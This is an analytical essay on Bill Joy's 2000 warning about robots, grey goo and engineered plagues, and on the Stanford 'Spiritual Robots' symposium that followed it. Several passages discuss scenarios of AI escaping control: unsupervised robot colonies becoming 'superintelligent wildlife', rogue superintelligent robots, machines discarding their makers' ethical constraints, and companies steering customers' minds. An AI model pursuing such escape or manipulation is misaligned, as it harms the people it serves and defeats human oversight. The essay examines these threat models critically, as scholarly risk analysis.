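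The mechanism in Moravec's passage is price. Ten million years ago, he writes, a sunken Isthmus of Panama separated South America's marsupials from the placental mammals of the north. The northern species had slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, and within a few thousand years of the isthmus rising they had eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials. Moravec argues that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot companies would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, bidding up prices until people could no longer afford what they need to live. People would be "squeezed out of existence" without being attacked.

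Moravec compares humans facing robots to marsupials facing superior competitors, but the marsupials did not build, own or tax those competitors. Moravec recognises this difference in his next paragraph, which Joy also quotes, where he says that governments could use taxes to support people in style on the robots' labour, "perhaps for a long while". Joy nevertheless calls the passage "a textbook dystopia" and takes Moravec to mean that humans clearly face extinction.

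The passage comes from chapter 5 of *Robot*, which is titled "The Age of Robots" according to Fehlinger (2001), *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list. Moravec (1993), *The Age of Robots*, is an earlier and much gentler version of the chapter. It also has a section on "The Short Run (early 2000s)", but that section deals with unemployment and doesn't mention marsupials. Moravec proposes taxing the robot industries and paying out the money as pensions, lowering the retirement age step by step towards birth. He looks forward to a long and comfortable retirement for the entire human race. The paper also appeared in 1994 in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference, edited by Max More, according to the catalogue entry *The age of robots* (1994).

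The pensions would last only as long as people controlled the companies. Moravec proposed to build the law into each company's software, much like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, so that the company would have no desire to cheat. He conceded that accident or malice might still produce a rogue robot with superhuman intelligence, and he wanted law-abiding companies to suppress it together. Ordinary companies would study their customers' minds so closely that they could steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". Moravec doesn't seem to have found this alarming, but it is close to Kaczynski's picture of people reduced to domestic animals.

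Moravec's statements elsewhere support Joy's darker reading. *Wired* ran an interview with him by Charles Platt in 1995, and Elon University keeps extracts from it. Moravec expected machines to gently eliminate humans and remember them kindly. He also described how people might lose control of robots. In Elon University's extract, a company puts a research colony of robots in space and then goes bankrupt. The unsupervised robots become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that turns all the material around it into machines. Joy was therefore probably right about where Moravec thought things would end, but he left out most of Moravec's ideas for delaying that outcome, apart from a mocking reference to laws that would make robots "nice".

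### Grey goo

Joy thought that self-replication, the ability to make copies that can also copy themselves, set the new technologies apart from older ones. A bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many". He had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where any system that sends and receives messages can also spread unwanted copies of a program. At worst, those copies disable machines or bring down a network. He feared that the same thing would happen in the physical world, where the damage couldn't be fixed by restarting a system.

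Joy takes his nanotechnology scenario from Drexler, who imagined artificial bacteria that destroy the biosphere. Drexler also imagined artificial plants that could crowd out real ones and cover the land with inedible foliage, even with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s. Nanotechnologists call this threat grey goo, although the machines need be neither grey nor gooey. The name is a reminder that something can outcompete living things and still be less valuable than a species of crabgrass. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Robert Freitas's technical analysis of the scenario, uses the more exact term "global ecophagy" instead, meaning the eating of the whole environment.

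Joy writes that grey goo "could stem from a simple laboratory accident". He compares it with the ice-nine of Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a form of ice that freezes the oceans. Drexler worried far less about accidents than about someone stealing or misusing assemblers. In *Engines of Creation* he argues that containing simple replicators would be "no great challenge", since they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. Engineers could give them a counter that stops them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. He also argues that replicators need not evolve. Living things can change gradually because they descend from ancestors that did, but a random change to a computer program usually breaks it, and the same would be true of a machine that runs on one.

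Joy judged some of Drexler's safeguards naive without specifying which. His distrust of software may be the reason, because a counter that limits copying has to work every time. That worry is fair for any single safeguard but less persuasive against several independent ones, since an accident would require all of them to fail together.

Joy also suggests that self-replication might be more fundamental than people thought, and so harder to control. He cites a *Nature* article by the biologist Stuart Kauffman about a short protein-like chain of 32 amino acids that helps to produce more of itself. This shows that replication can be chemically simple, but it has little bearing on grey goo, which would have to find its own raw materials and energy outdoors while competing with organisms that already do this well.

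Drexler later withdrew much of the scenario. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler now held that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't require self-replicating machines, though the laws of physics still allow runaway ones. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from the serious concerns raised by advanced nanotechnology. If manufacturers have no use for free-living replicators, they are unlikely to release one by mistake. Someone could still build one on purpose, but that danger depends on who has the knowledge and the motive.

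### Mass destruction by knowledge

Joy called this danger knowledge-enabled mass destruction, meaning mass harm that requires only know-how. He contrasted it with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes tended to require large-scale activity. Governments ran most of this work in military laboratories. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and Joy expected that misusing them would require neither large facilities nor rare materials.

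Joy's picture of the culprit comes from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, which he had read almost 20 years earlier. In it, a molecular biologist loses his family to a senseless murder, goes mad and takes revenge with a contagious disease that kills selectively. Joy remembered the book while thinking about Kaczynski, and remarked that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy had many other questions about genetic engineering, including food labelling and the risk of dividing humanity into unequal species, but his main concern was that it gives people the power to create a White Plague by accident or on purpose.

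Pairing Kaczynski with Herbert's novel is more persuasive than using the novel alone. Kaczynski was real, had scientific training and worked by himself, so Joy didn't have to imagine the motive. He still had to show that such a person could make the disease, and his evidence for that is thin. He mentions that American regulators had approved about 50 genetically engineered crops for unlimited release, and that such varieties made up more than half of the world's soybeans. This shows how far the industry had come, but not what one person could do in a private laboratory.

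His best evidence comes late in the essay, where he discusses why the United States gave up biological weapons. He says creating them would have taken an enormous effort, but other states or terrorists could then have copied them easily. This example supports a weaker claim than that "knowledge alone" is enough, since somebody has to do the hard work first. It is still worrying, because once that work is published or stolen, a small group might be able to copy it.

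Drexler had made much the same contrast in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He pointed out that nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, and that reactors and weapons systems are large enough for inspectors to find. Dangerous replicators would be microscopic and artificial intelligence would be software, he argued, so nobody could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough. Joy quotes the book's section on dangers but doesn't credit Drexler with this comparison. He may have got it from the book, or he may equally have thought of it himself, since nuclear weapons were the obvious comparison for an American of his age.

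Drexler used the contrast to argue that a ban would be almost impossible to verify. A speaker in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* drew a similar conclusion from Joy's version, putting the chance of stopping such technologies at "essentially zero" because they require no special materials. Joy's proposed remedy becomes harder to enforce as the damage becomes easier for one person to do.

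### Shields and escape

If defences worked, people could accept the other dangers and protect themselves. Drexler had proposed this, so Joy had to answer him. In rough outline, *Engines of Creation* proposes that whoever develops assemblers first should use the lead to keep them under control, and give the public limited assemblers that make only harmless products. Researchers run experiments in sealed, thumb-sized laboratories, each with a working space no wider than a human hair and a charge that destroys the contents if anyone tries to open the laboratory. There they repeatedly test artificial defences against artificial threats. After tests in space, the winning design becomes an "active shield", a population of nanomachines that hunt down dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria.

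Drexler thought such a shield could work mainly because immune systems have withstood molecular invaders for a billion years, despite many failures, and because defenders usually have local advantages such as prepared positions and stockpiles. But he admitted that timing was a serious problem. Dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than a defence against them, so the threat would exist for a period before the shield did.

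Joy answers with Drexler's own comparison to an immune system. Immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and he claims that "nothing could prevent" a nanotechnological shield from doing the same to the biosphere. He gives no argument for that certainty, but his objection is stronger than he makes it look. A species survives autoimmune disease because it has many members and the disease harms only some of them, whereas there is only one biosphere. Reliable immune systems also evolved through the deaths of organisms with unreliable ones, and nobody could safely develop a planetary shield that way.

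He also recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had said that local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles, but that a national umbrella was nonsense. Letting through a few per cent of replicators could be much worse, because the survivors can multiply. But an immune system doesn't have to kill every germ at the first attempt, because it keeps fighting, and a shield that could also multiply might do the same.

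Joy leaves out a stronger reply to Drexler. Drexler's confidence in a defence against nanomachines depends on automated engineers that work a million times faster than people, and these would be artificial intelligences of just the kind Joy feared. People would have to trust superhuman machines before they could get the defence. Drexler accepted this and expected that AI systems could check and balance one another, but for Joy, relying on them would have replaced one danger with another.

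After discussing nanotechnology, Joy adds that "similar difficulties apply" to defences against robots and engineered diseases. This is the weakest part of his answer. Vaccines and quarantine already defend against disease without attacking the biosphere. They may be too slow against an engineered plague, but Joy would have to argue this separately, because the autoimmune problem he sees in a nanotechnology shield has no obvious counterpart in medicine.

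Joy gives less space to the idea of leaving Earth. Some people were suggesting that humanity colonise the galaxy with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves as they travel between stars. Joy writes that if Kurzweil and Moravec were right, people might have to leave by the middle of the twenty-first century. He asks who would be responsible for the majority left behind. He also suspects that the dangers would follow the colonists, which seems likely if they travelled in self-replicating machines.

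### The odds

Joy cites two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more in *The End of the World* (1996). Kurzweil believed that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", but added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy finds neither estimate encouraging, and notes that both leave out terrible outcomes short of extinction.

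The numbers are hard to use. Joy doesn't say what period Leslie's estimate covers, and 30 per cent over a century is a very different risk from 30 per cent over a thousand years. Kurzweil's remark is consistent with any chance of failure from zero to just under a half. Neither man worked out his figure from Joy's premises, and Kurzweil isn't an independent source, since Joy had already relied on him for his claims about robots.

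In a note, Joy explains that Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction becomes substantially higher for anyone who accepts the "doomsday argument" of the physicist Brandon Carter. If humanity spreads through the galaxy and lasts for ages, the people alive today are among the very earliest humans, perhaps in the first 0.001 per cent. In that case, 100,000 times as many people will have lived in total as have lived so far, and it would be a remarkable coincidence to find oneself so near the beginning. If humanity dies out soon, a person alive today has a much more ordinary place. Carter concludes that people should give somewhat more weight to an early end. As Leslie says in the passage Joy quotes, the argument can only be used to revise estimates that people have made on other grounds, so it can't make up for a lack of evidence about robots or germs.

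Kurzweil explained his optimism more fully in *An Oral History Interview with Ray Kurzweil, Part 3 of 4*, recorded for the American Foundation for the Blind. He mentions that technology made possible a hundred million deaths in the two world wars, but still thinks people have gained much more from it than they have suffered. That is a reasonable judgement about the past, but it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because only a species that has survived so far can look back on its record.

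### What each scenario requires

The table sets out where Joy got each premise and which of his scenarios depends on it.

| Premise | Where Joy found it | His own grounds | Scenario that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A millionfold gain in computing by 2030 | Hasslacher and Reed | Experience of chip design and Moore's law | Robots |
| 2. Enough power for intelligent robots | Kurzweil and Moravec | None; his experience pointed the other way | Robots |
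| 3. Robots displace people | Moravec; Kaczynski, through Kurzweil's book | Unintended consequences in complex systems | Robots |
| 4. Self-replication multiplies accidents | Drexler | Work on computer networks | Grey goo and engineered plague |
| 5. Knowledge alone suffices | Herbert's novel; Drexler had made a similar contrast | Comparison with older weapons | Engineered plague and deliberate grey goo |
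| 6. Shields and escape fail | Clarke on missile defence; a reply to Drexler | The autoimmune objection | All |
| 7. The odds are bad | Leslie and Kurzweil | None | None; it adds urgency |

The robot scenario requires the first three premises to hold and every defence to fail. It doesn't depend on knowledge-enabled mass destruction, because a few large corporations with enormous factories could displace people as thoroughly as a lone genius could. In Moravec's account, corporations displace them.

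Germs already reproduce, so an engineered plague would not require anyone to invent self-replication or build an intelligent machine to spread it. The plague scenario depends on how easily a small group could make a dangerous germ and how well medicine could respond. Joy says that greater computing power would combine with genetics to transform the world, but he never suggests that a plague would have to wait for a millionfold gain in that power. Grey goo would require assemblers, which Joy expected to follow from molecular electronics, but the machines would not need to be intelligent.

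Joy groups these dangers under the abbreviation GNR, but his case is better understood as separate arguments that lead to the same conclusion. Showing that Kurzweil and Moravec were wrong about computers would answer the robot scenario but not the plague scenario, and finding the plague plausible gives a reader no more reason to believe in the robots.

Each additional route to disaster raises the total risk. If two independent technologies each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 19 per cent. Joy can therefore reasonably combine the dangers when he argues for general caution. But he can't use the evidence for the best-supported danger to justify asking researchers in a different field to stop.

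### From one robot to a robot species

In Joy's argument, self-replication links robots to the other two technologies. He makes the connection in a single sentence, writing that once an intelligent robot exists, "it is only a small step to a robot species", meaning an intelligent robot that can make evolved copies of itself.

Moravec had given him some reason to think so. In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicts that machines will eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. The most advanced robots in his 1993 paper can carry out general orders such as "make more robots" or "make a smarter robot". If a machine can do everything that human engineers can do, it can presumably build another machine like itself.

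The step to self-replication is small for a robot's mind, since anyone with a second suitable computer can copy a program. The body is much harder to copy. A robot as capable as a human engineer couldn't build another robot alone, and neither could the engineer. Both would need chips, motors and metals, and therefore the factories, mines and power stations that supply them. An entire economy staffed by robots could reproduce itself, and this is what Moravec had in mind when he wrote about robot industries competing for matter and energy. But robots would first have to take over most industrial work, and by then they would already have displaced people from most jobs. Self-replication would therefore be a late result of the displacement Joy feared rather than its cause.

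Reproducing through factories would also be slow. Twenty doublings turn one machine into about a million. A germ or an assembler that copied itself every hour would complete them in less than a day, but a robot industry that doubled every year would need 20 years, and people would have time to notice. Joy's warning that one bot can quickly become many applies far better to germs and grey goo than to robots.

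The word "evolved" is also questionable, because robots would not evolve as animals do if Drexler was right that random changes usually break programs. They could improve by designing better successors, as Moravec expected, but the direction of improvement would then depend on their goals, which their makers would set at first. Joy doesn't explain why robots would want to multiply or escape human control. He refers to the Borg of *Star Trek* and other science fiction in which machines throw off their makers' ethical constraints. Moravec's explanation is less dramatic and more plausible, since competing companies have a commercial reason to order more and better robots.

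### What Joy did not borrow

The most personal part of Joy's argument is his distrust of people's ability to design reliable systems. He had tried throughout his career to build reliable software, and he writes that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec had given this problem much weight. It affects almost every premise, because laws for robots, counters in replicators and planetary shields would all have to work the first time.

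But Joy's experience with software also counts against his forecast. If people are so bad at software, they may not manage to write an intelligent program by 2030. Joy uses his experience only to predict that such machines would turn out badly, never to doubt that they would come. The two positions are compatible if people can produce intelligence without understanding it, for instance by copying a brain. Bad designers might well then build a capable machine they couldn't control. Joy doesn't make this argument, though it would have strengthened his case.

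The seven premises also don't explain why well-informed people would go ahead with something that might destroy them. Joy found an explanation in the history of the Manhattan Project. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues began work on the bomb because they feared Hitler would get one. After Germany surrendered, some physicists thought they should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the future United Nations would know about atomic weapons. Joy suspects that the real reason was momentum, because the first test was so close. The physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but went ahead after a revised calculation reduced the chance of destroying the world to three in a million. Joy also quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that the bomb was dropped on Japan because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

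Joy got these facts from histories and a documentary film, but he applied them to his own field himself. He thought the position in 2000 was worse in one respect, because the physicists had a war and a terrible enemy to justify their work, while his colleagues were acting out of habit, curiosity and the hope of profit. Kurzweil and Moravec had concluded from such pressures that nobody could stop the process, but Joy treated the bomb as a mistake people could learn from.

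Joy's judgment that the outcome would be a loss was also his own, and his argument depends on it. Moravec accepted that robots would take humanity's place and regarded them as its children. Joy replied that they "would in no sense be our children", and that people who moved their minds into machines would probably lose their humanity as well. The two men largely agreed about what would happen but disagreed about whether it would be a loss, which estimates of computing power can't settle. A reader who shares Moravec's view of robots as humanity's children could accept the first three premises and welcome the outcome.

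A search of Joy's essay and its 15 notes finds no mention of three older writers on thinking machines. Alan Turing had suggested in the early 1950s that machines might one day take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had warned about machines that pursue the wrong purpose. The statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965 an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. John von Neumann's name occurs only in the phrase "von Neumann probes". Joy comes closest to this older literature when he quotes George Dyson's history *Darwin Among the Machines* and mentions Asimov's laws in a note. He may have read the others and seen no need to cite them in a magazine, but he built his case from Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler.

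## What happened at the Stanford symposium of 1 April 2000?

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised the symposium and moderated its panel. Shortly after his essay came out, Joy shared the stage with Kurzweil and Moravec, the two forecasters whose books had alarmed him. The free programme ran from 1:00 to 5:30 on a Saturday afternoon, and the audience could take part in the last third.

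The sponsors included Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy, its Symbolic Systems Program, two research centres, one for language and one for computing in the humanities, and a futurist club at the business school. The announcement naming them appears in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (Engelbart, 2000), which Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, forwarded to a mailing list three days before the event. He asked whether people would become "collectively capable enough, soon enough" to deal with such problems.

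Five people spoke besides Hofstadter, Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec. John Holland had invented genetic algorithms, which improve solutions to a problem by imitating natural selection. John Koza had extended the method to whole computer programs and called it genetic programming. Ralph Merkle was a nanotechnology researcher. Kevin Kelly was an editor at *Wired*, and the radio astronomer Frank Drake headed the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations.

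Callison-Burch announced the symposium on the technology site Slashdot in *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, and one commenter argued that it was an April Fool's joke, partly because the organisers had posted no abstracts. The event was real and drew a large crowd. *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an attendee's report published on the Ceptual Institute's website, puts the audience at 700 to 800. Gina Miller quotes Spike Jones, a member of the Extropians' mailing list, who guessed a couple of thousand, including people who couldn't get in. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* describes a packed overflow room with a live video feed, and an afternoon of failing microphones and lights that suddenly dimmed.

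### Recordings and notes

Hofstadter had planned to sell a videotape, and Jones overheard him expressing discomfort at the several video cameras and many pocket recorders in the hall. Official recordings did come out. Tripathi (2000), in *spiritual robots replace us?*, told humanities scholars that *Dr. Dobb's*, a programmers' magazine, was putting the talks online in instalments that June and that the Stanford Channel was selling tapes. The Foresight Institute, in its notice *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, recommended the talks as the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years.

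Organism.earth transcribed Moravec's talk word for word, and Kelly later published a written version of his answer. The accounts of the other speakers below come from notes and messages that audience members wrote in the days after the symposium.

Such notes can be wrong. According to the Ceptual Institute's report, Moravec said that robots then had 10 MIPS and needed 1,000 or more to match living things, but in the transcript he says they already had 1,000. A joke by Joy also survives in two versions. Hofstadter had asked him, as an expert on operating systems, whether software was keeping up. According to *Wired*'s news site, in a passage that Eliezer Yudkowsky reposted on the Extropians' list, Joy answered that the size of operating systems seemed to follow Moore's law while their function stayed fixed. Jeff Davis, who was in the room, paraphrased the answer as "A bigger pile of the same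 crap." Both versions make the same point and mention laughter. The notes are probably a good guide to what a speaker argued, but less reliable for exact figures and phrases.

### Whom Hofstadter invited

According to the Ceptual Institute's report, Hofstadter told the audience that he had organised the day for selfish reasons. He was looking for a theory that would make sense of scientific discoveries and human experience together. An attendee, in a message that Max More answered, put Hofstadter's real question as "Who will be we in 2100?" This question is about identity, for instance whether a mind moved into a machine is still the same person, and whether future people would count such minds among themselves.

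In the same report, the attendee calls the symposium the second in an impromptu series but does not describe the first. Hofstadter had run five public symposia at Stanford in the autumn of 1997, as a visiting professor, on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity, according to the catalogue entry for a recording of the last one, *The Big Picture Part 2*. The attendee may have counted those five as a single event or meant a different meeting.

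Hofstadter admitted stacking the panel, but his listeners disagreed about how. One of them, Ken Clements, thought he had invited nobody from the anti-technology movement, leaving Joy to represent that side alone. Linksvayer corrected him, saying that the panel lacked people who think only a living brain can be intelligent, and that such people need not object to technology. The Ceptual Institute's report supports Linksvayer. According to the report, Hofstadter wanted people who were open to sentience in many kinds of systems, and he did not want a debate about whether artificial intelligences could be conscious.

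Hofstadter chose speakers who already accepted that machines could in principle think, which kept out people like Searle, whose argument with Kurzweil in the hotel bar had started Joy's worries. This probably made for a better afternoon, since a debate about consciousness could easily have used up all the time. But it also means that the panel's agreement on this premise is no evidence that it is true. The speakers' disagreement is more informative, because some of them rejected the forecasts even though they shared the premise.

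Natasha Vita-More had announced the symposium on the Extropians' mailing list by 19 March, when Doug Jones replied that he might drive up from the Mojave Desert. Another member posted the details on 27 March. Leitl (2000) posted the full text on 30 March and asked who else was going, and a reply to his message shows that he also sent it to a second transhumanist list. Christine Peterson, the executive director of the Foresight Institute, sent the announcement to the institute's friends. She expected that things might "get a bit heated" and asked them to help keep the tone friendly.

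Of the nine speakers, Merkle had the clearest ties to these circles. Peterson called him "Foresight's own Ralph Merkle", and Jones called him "our own Ralph Merkle". Moravec had published in the transhumanists' journal, and Joy had spoken at Foresight's first conference, but neither fact shows that they were members. The announcements mention no such tie for Holland, Koza, Drake or Kelly. Hofstadter discussed the symposium with More, the president of the Extropy Institute, but only the day before, too late to affect the guest list. More urged him to take up the question of identity.

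Stanford departments sponsored the event and Slashdot advertised it to programmers in general, so it was a university symposium rather than a transhumanist meeting, although transhumanists attended enthusiastically. Clements thought most of the ideas would not have seemed advanced to people on the Extropians' list but were "quite a lot for a public meeting".

### How soon?

Linksvayer heard two debates that afternoon, one about how soon machines would match human intelligence and the other about whether to give up dangerous technologies. In the first, Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines to reach that level sooner than Holland and Koza did.

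Kurzweil went first. The Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000) reprints notes by Craig Kaplan, another attendee, in which Kurzweil predicts that by 2050 a computer costing $1,000 will be at least as powerful as all human brains combined. This fits fairly well with the schedule in his book, on which $1,000 would buy the power of about a billion brains in 2050. There were about six billion people in 2000, so matching them all would take two or three more years. Since Kurzweil expected computing power to double at ever shorter intervals, he could still give the date as 2050.

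Moravec spent most of his talk on practical robots and only a little on the several decades of robot generations he expected to follow. He began by describing how slow progress had been. In 1979 the Stanford cart, the subject of his thesis, took about five hours to cross 30 metres of a cluttered room. By 2000 research robots could find their way down corridors using two-dimensional maps, but they got lost or stuck about once a day. A computer with 1,000 MIPS could build a three-dimensional map about once a second. Moravec expected robots with such maps to run for months without getting lost, which would probably be good enough for a first range of products.

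Moravec had looked for an animal whose nervous system matched 1,000 MIPS, and chose the guppy. He used the same method as for his retina estimate, and acknowledged in the talk that Kurzweil would get a larger number by imitating individual neurons. On Moravec's scale, a human brain needs 100,000 times the computing power of his guppy, or about 17 doublings. He allowed 30 or 40 years, so he was assuming roughly two years per doubling, slower than the pace he had reported for the 1990s.

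Moravec's robot vacuum cleaner shows why he thought a guppy's intelligence would be worth money. Companies had tried to sell robotic cleaning machines in the 1980s and failed, because a specialist had to map every room and come back whenever the customer wanted a new area cleaned. It was cheaper to pay someone the minimum wage to push a machine. Moravec's cleaner would do its own mapping, work out when nobody was at home, and return to a docking station to recharge and empty its dust. The owner would clear the bin about once a month. This prediction is much more modest than Kurzweil's. It is also much easier to check, because each step has a customer and a price to beat, while nobody could say what a buyer would do with the power of six billion brains.

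Koza offered a measure of his own, which he called the brain-second. In Kaplan's notes, he gives the brain about 10¹² connections, each of which can process information in about a millisecond:

10¹² connections × 1,000 operations per second = 10¹⁵ operations per second.

A brain-second is the work that a brain does in one second at that rate. Koza's figure is ten times Moravec's estimate and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. He used it to describe how much computing he needed for his own work in genetic programming, which starts with many random programs, keeps the ones that do best at a task, recombines them and repeats the process for many generations. Koza reported that his experiments began to produce results comparable to human performance once they had used between one and three brain-seconds of computing.

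Linksvayer recalled that a single brain-second took months on an ordinary computer, which is consistent with Kurzweil's figures. The personal computer in Kurzweil's book did 150 million calculations a second, so it would have needed about 11 weeks to perform the 10¹⁵ calculations in a brain-second. Linksvayer understood Koza to mean that needing so much computing to learn something a brain does in a second was a huge barrier to machine intelligence. The argument confused him at the time, because a program only has to learn a skill once. Kurzweil later made the same reply, using the example of his speech recognition software. Once one computer has learned to recognise speech, anyone can copy the program for almost nothing.

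The reply counters the claim that each intelligent machine would be enormously expensive, but it doesn't address the cost of the first one. A mind has many skills that must work together, so the search for a whole mind could take far more computing than the searches for its parts combined. Koza's numbers come from small, separate problems and don't show how fast the computing required would rise. They are consistent with his pessimism about 2030, but also with Moravec's view that researchers would find the programs once they had enough computing power, since the computer did much of the finding in Koza's experiments.

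Holland's doubts were about knowledge. In Kaplan's notes, Holland says that the problems a lizard faces are much more complicated than chess or Go, and he seems convinced that software's effectiveness is nowhere near doubling every 18 months. Kurzweil had claimed in his talk that something like Moore's law applied to software too. Linksvayer was eager to hear the reasons, but when Holland asked for them, Kurzweil mentioned only better programming tools. Better tools help programmers write more code, but to support Kurzweil's dates they would have to help people find new methods, and he apparently gave no evidence for that.

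Holland compared machine intelligence to fusion power. He thought fusion had failed, despite billions in government spending over five decades, because the theory was not good enough. The comparison is less damaging to Moravec than to Kurzweil, because Moravec could blame the slow progress of artificial intelligence on weak computers, whereas fusion researchers had the means to run large experiments. But Holland was right that neither forecaster could cite a theory of intelligence, and a good one would have made their dates much more credible.

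Someone then asked whether a computer from 2000 could run an intelligent program written with the knowledge people might have in 100 years. Kurzweil and Moravec both seemed to answer that it would have too little memory and speed. Linksvayer accepted the point about memory but wondered why the program couldn't run very slowly. On Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, a personal computer of 150 MIPS would need almost eight days for each second of thought, and on Kurzweil's it would need more than four years. A program that slow would be useless in practice but still intelligent, and nobody in 2000 knew how to write one. Moravec could have replied that researchers can't improve a program if they have to wait a week for one second of its behaviour, so faster computers would help them learn how to write such a program as well as run it.

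Another comment from the audience was about a robot that could walk with only 12 transistors, although it was extremely hard to make robots walk using computers with many MIPS. Moravec seemed to answer that tiny digital computers would eventually be cheaper than such analogue circuits, however complicated the programs had to be. Linksvayer pointed out that those computers didn't exist yet. The example suggests that a clever design can sometimes replace an enormous amount of computing, which makes any date based on computing power alone less certain, whether it turns out to be too early or too late.

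According to Linksvayer, Kelly's answer to the symposium's question was "NO WAY". Kelly doesn't use those words in his own version, also titled *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, where he writes that replacement "seems unlikely". The argument is much the same in both. New species rarely replace old ones, because it is easier to find a new niche than to take an occupied one, and most extinctions have other causes, such as changes in climate. Machines would fill many specialised niches, as calculators already did. A calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, but nobody feels threatened by it, because its intelligence is so different. Kelly expected future machines to resemble "artificial aliens" more than artificial humans.

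This directly answers Moravec's story about the marsupials, since both men argue from natural history. Kelly may well be right about what usually happens to species, but Moravec's robots would be general-purpose machines that would not keep to a niche of their own. Moravec expected them to compete with people for matter, energy and space. Calculators are reassuring because they do only one thing. Kelly also argues that if people turned into robots by 2100, civilised humans would have lasted only about 400 generations, the shortest span of any species in history. This argument is weak because our species is far older than its cities, and a short past would not protect it anyway.

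Drake contributed less to the dispute. He described progress in the search for extraterrestrial signals and remarked that a radio telescope costs about as much per pound as hamburger.

### Joy and the rest of the panel

Hofstadter described two ways in which technology might destroy the planet. In the "High IQ" scenario, as Kaplan recorded it, intelligent machines take over the Earth and perhaps eliminate humanity. The "Low IQ" scenario is grey goo. Hofstadter and Joy both raised the possibility of disaster, but Joy was the only speaker who wanted to stop the research.

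Joy repeated the argument of his essay with a different emphasis. Kaplan reported that he named all three technologies, but Linksvayer remembered him speaking mostly about disease. Joy argued that millions of people are dangerously disturbed, and that if a few of them could make a very deadly germ in a basement, everyone might die. He reminded his listeners of medieval armies that threw plague victims over city walls, and he quoted at length Einstein's warning about the atom. Focusing on germs was sensible in front of this panel, because the danger doesn't depend on any forecast about intelligent machines. Jones thought Joy might have convinced more people if he had published this talk instead of the essay, but also that Merkle had done far better.

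Linksvayer believed that Joy had put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent. Linksvayer was not certain of the figure, and his memory is the only source for it. The range also fits the estimates by Leslie and Kurzweil in Joy's essay, so Joy may have been quoting them again rather than giving his own estimate. Linksvayer did not get the impression that the other speakers ruled out extinction. They disagreed with Joy mainly about what to do.

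In Linksvayer's account, Koza supported Joy, while Merkle and Moravec opposed him with some help from Kurzweil. Linksvayer doesn't explain what Koza said in Joy's favour, and Kaplan's notes on Koza deal only with computing, so Koza's support for Joy is poorly documented. Holland took a position in between. He saw the same kinds of danger in the Manhattan Project, and wanted similar bodies to regulate the new technologies and promote discussion, to help people avoid big, irreversible mistakes.

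Moravec gave the most developed reply, which is recorded in the transcript. He argued that dynamite already reproduced itself in a sense, because knowledge of how to make it had spread from person to person through books, and that anybody could build a fertiliser bomb. The result was isolated attacks, which societies had developed ways to counter, just as organisms had evolved immune systems. An engineered disease might do considerable damage if someone released it, he said, but the world would then mobilise a thousand times as many people against it as had created it. He thought the most likely source of such a disease was a well-funded military laboratory, not a lone individual.

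Dynamite is a poor analogy for what Joy feared. Knowledge of how to make it spreads, but each attack harms a limited number of people and leaves everyone else time to respond. A contagious disease keeps spreading while the defenders work on a cure. Having more defenders helps only if they can produce and distribute the cure fast enough, which Moravec did not show. His point about medicine is stronger. Doctors in 2000 understood infection and could treat many diseases that were hopeless during the plagues, so Joy's medieval examples overstated how helpless people would be.

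Merkle sat next to Joy for most of the day and argued with him several times. He opposed relinquishment, partly because less scrupulous people would develop the technology anyway. To limit the risk of runaway nanomachines, he favoured a "broadcast architecture", in which the machines depend on instructions from outside. Few people in the audience raised their hands when he asked who had heard of it. Merkle also wanted to ask of every technology whether it mainly helped attackers, like nuclear weapons, or defenders, like castles. Much of his case depended on the answer for nanotechnology, but when Joy asked him for it, he avoided a clear answer, according to the Ceptual Institute's report.

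Late in the afternoon Kurzweil made fun of Joy with a mock press release, in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on software and hardware because it might do harm. Everyone laughed except Joy. Less than half an hour later, just before the end, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything at full speed was probably naive and that some caution was probably wise. Both incidents come from one report, whose writer laughed at the joke and thought the concession was sincere, though it "came a little late in the day". The concession was also small, since Kurzweil didn't say which work should slow down and Joy had asked for much more than caution.

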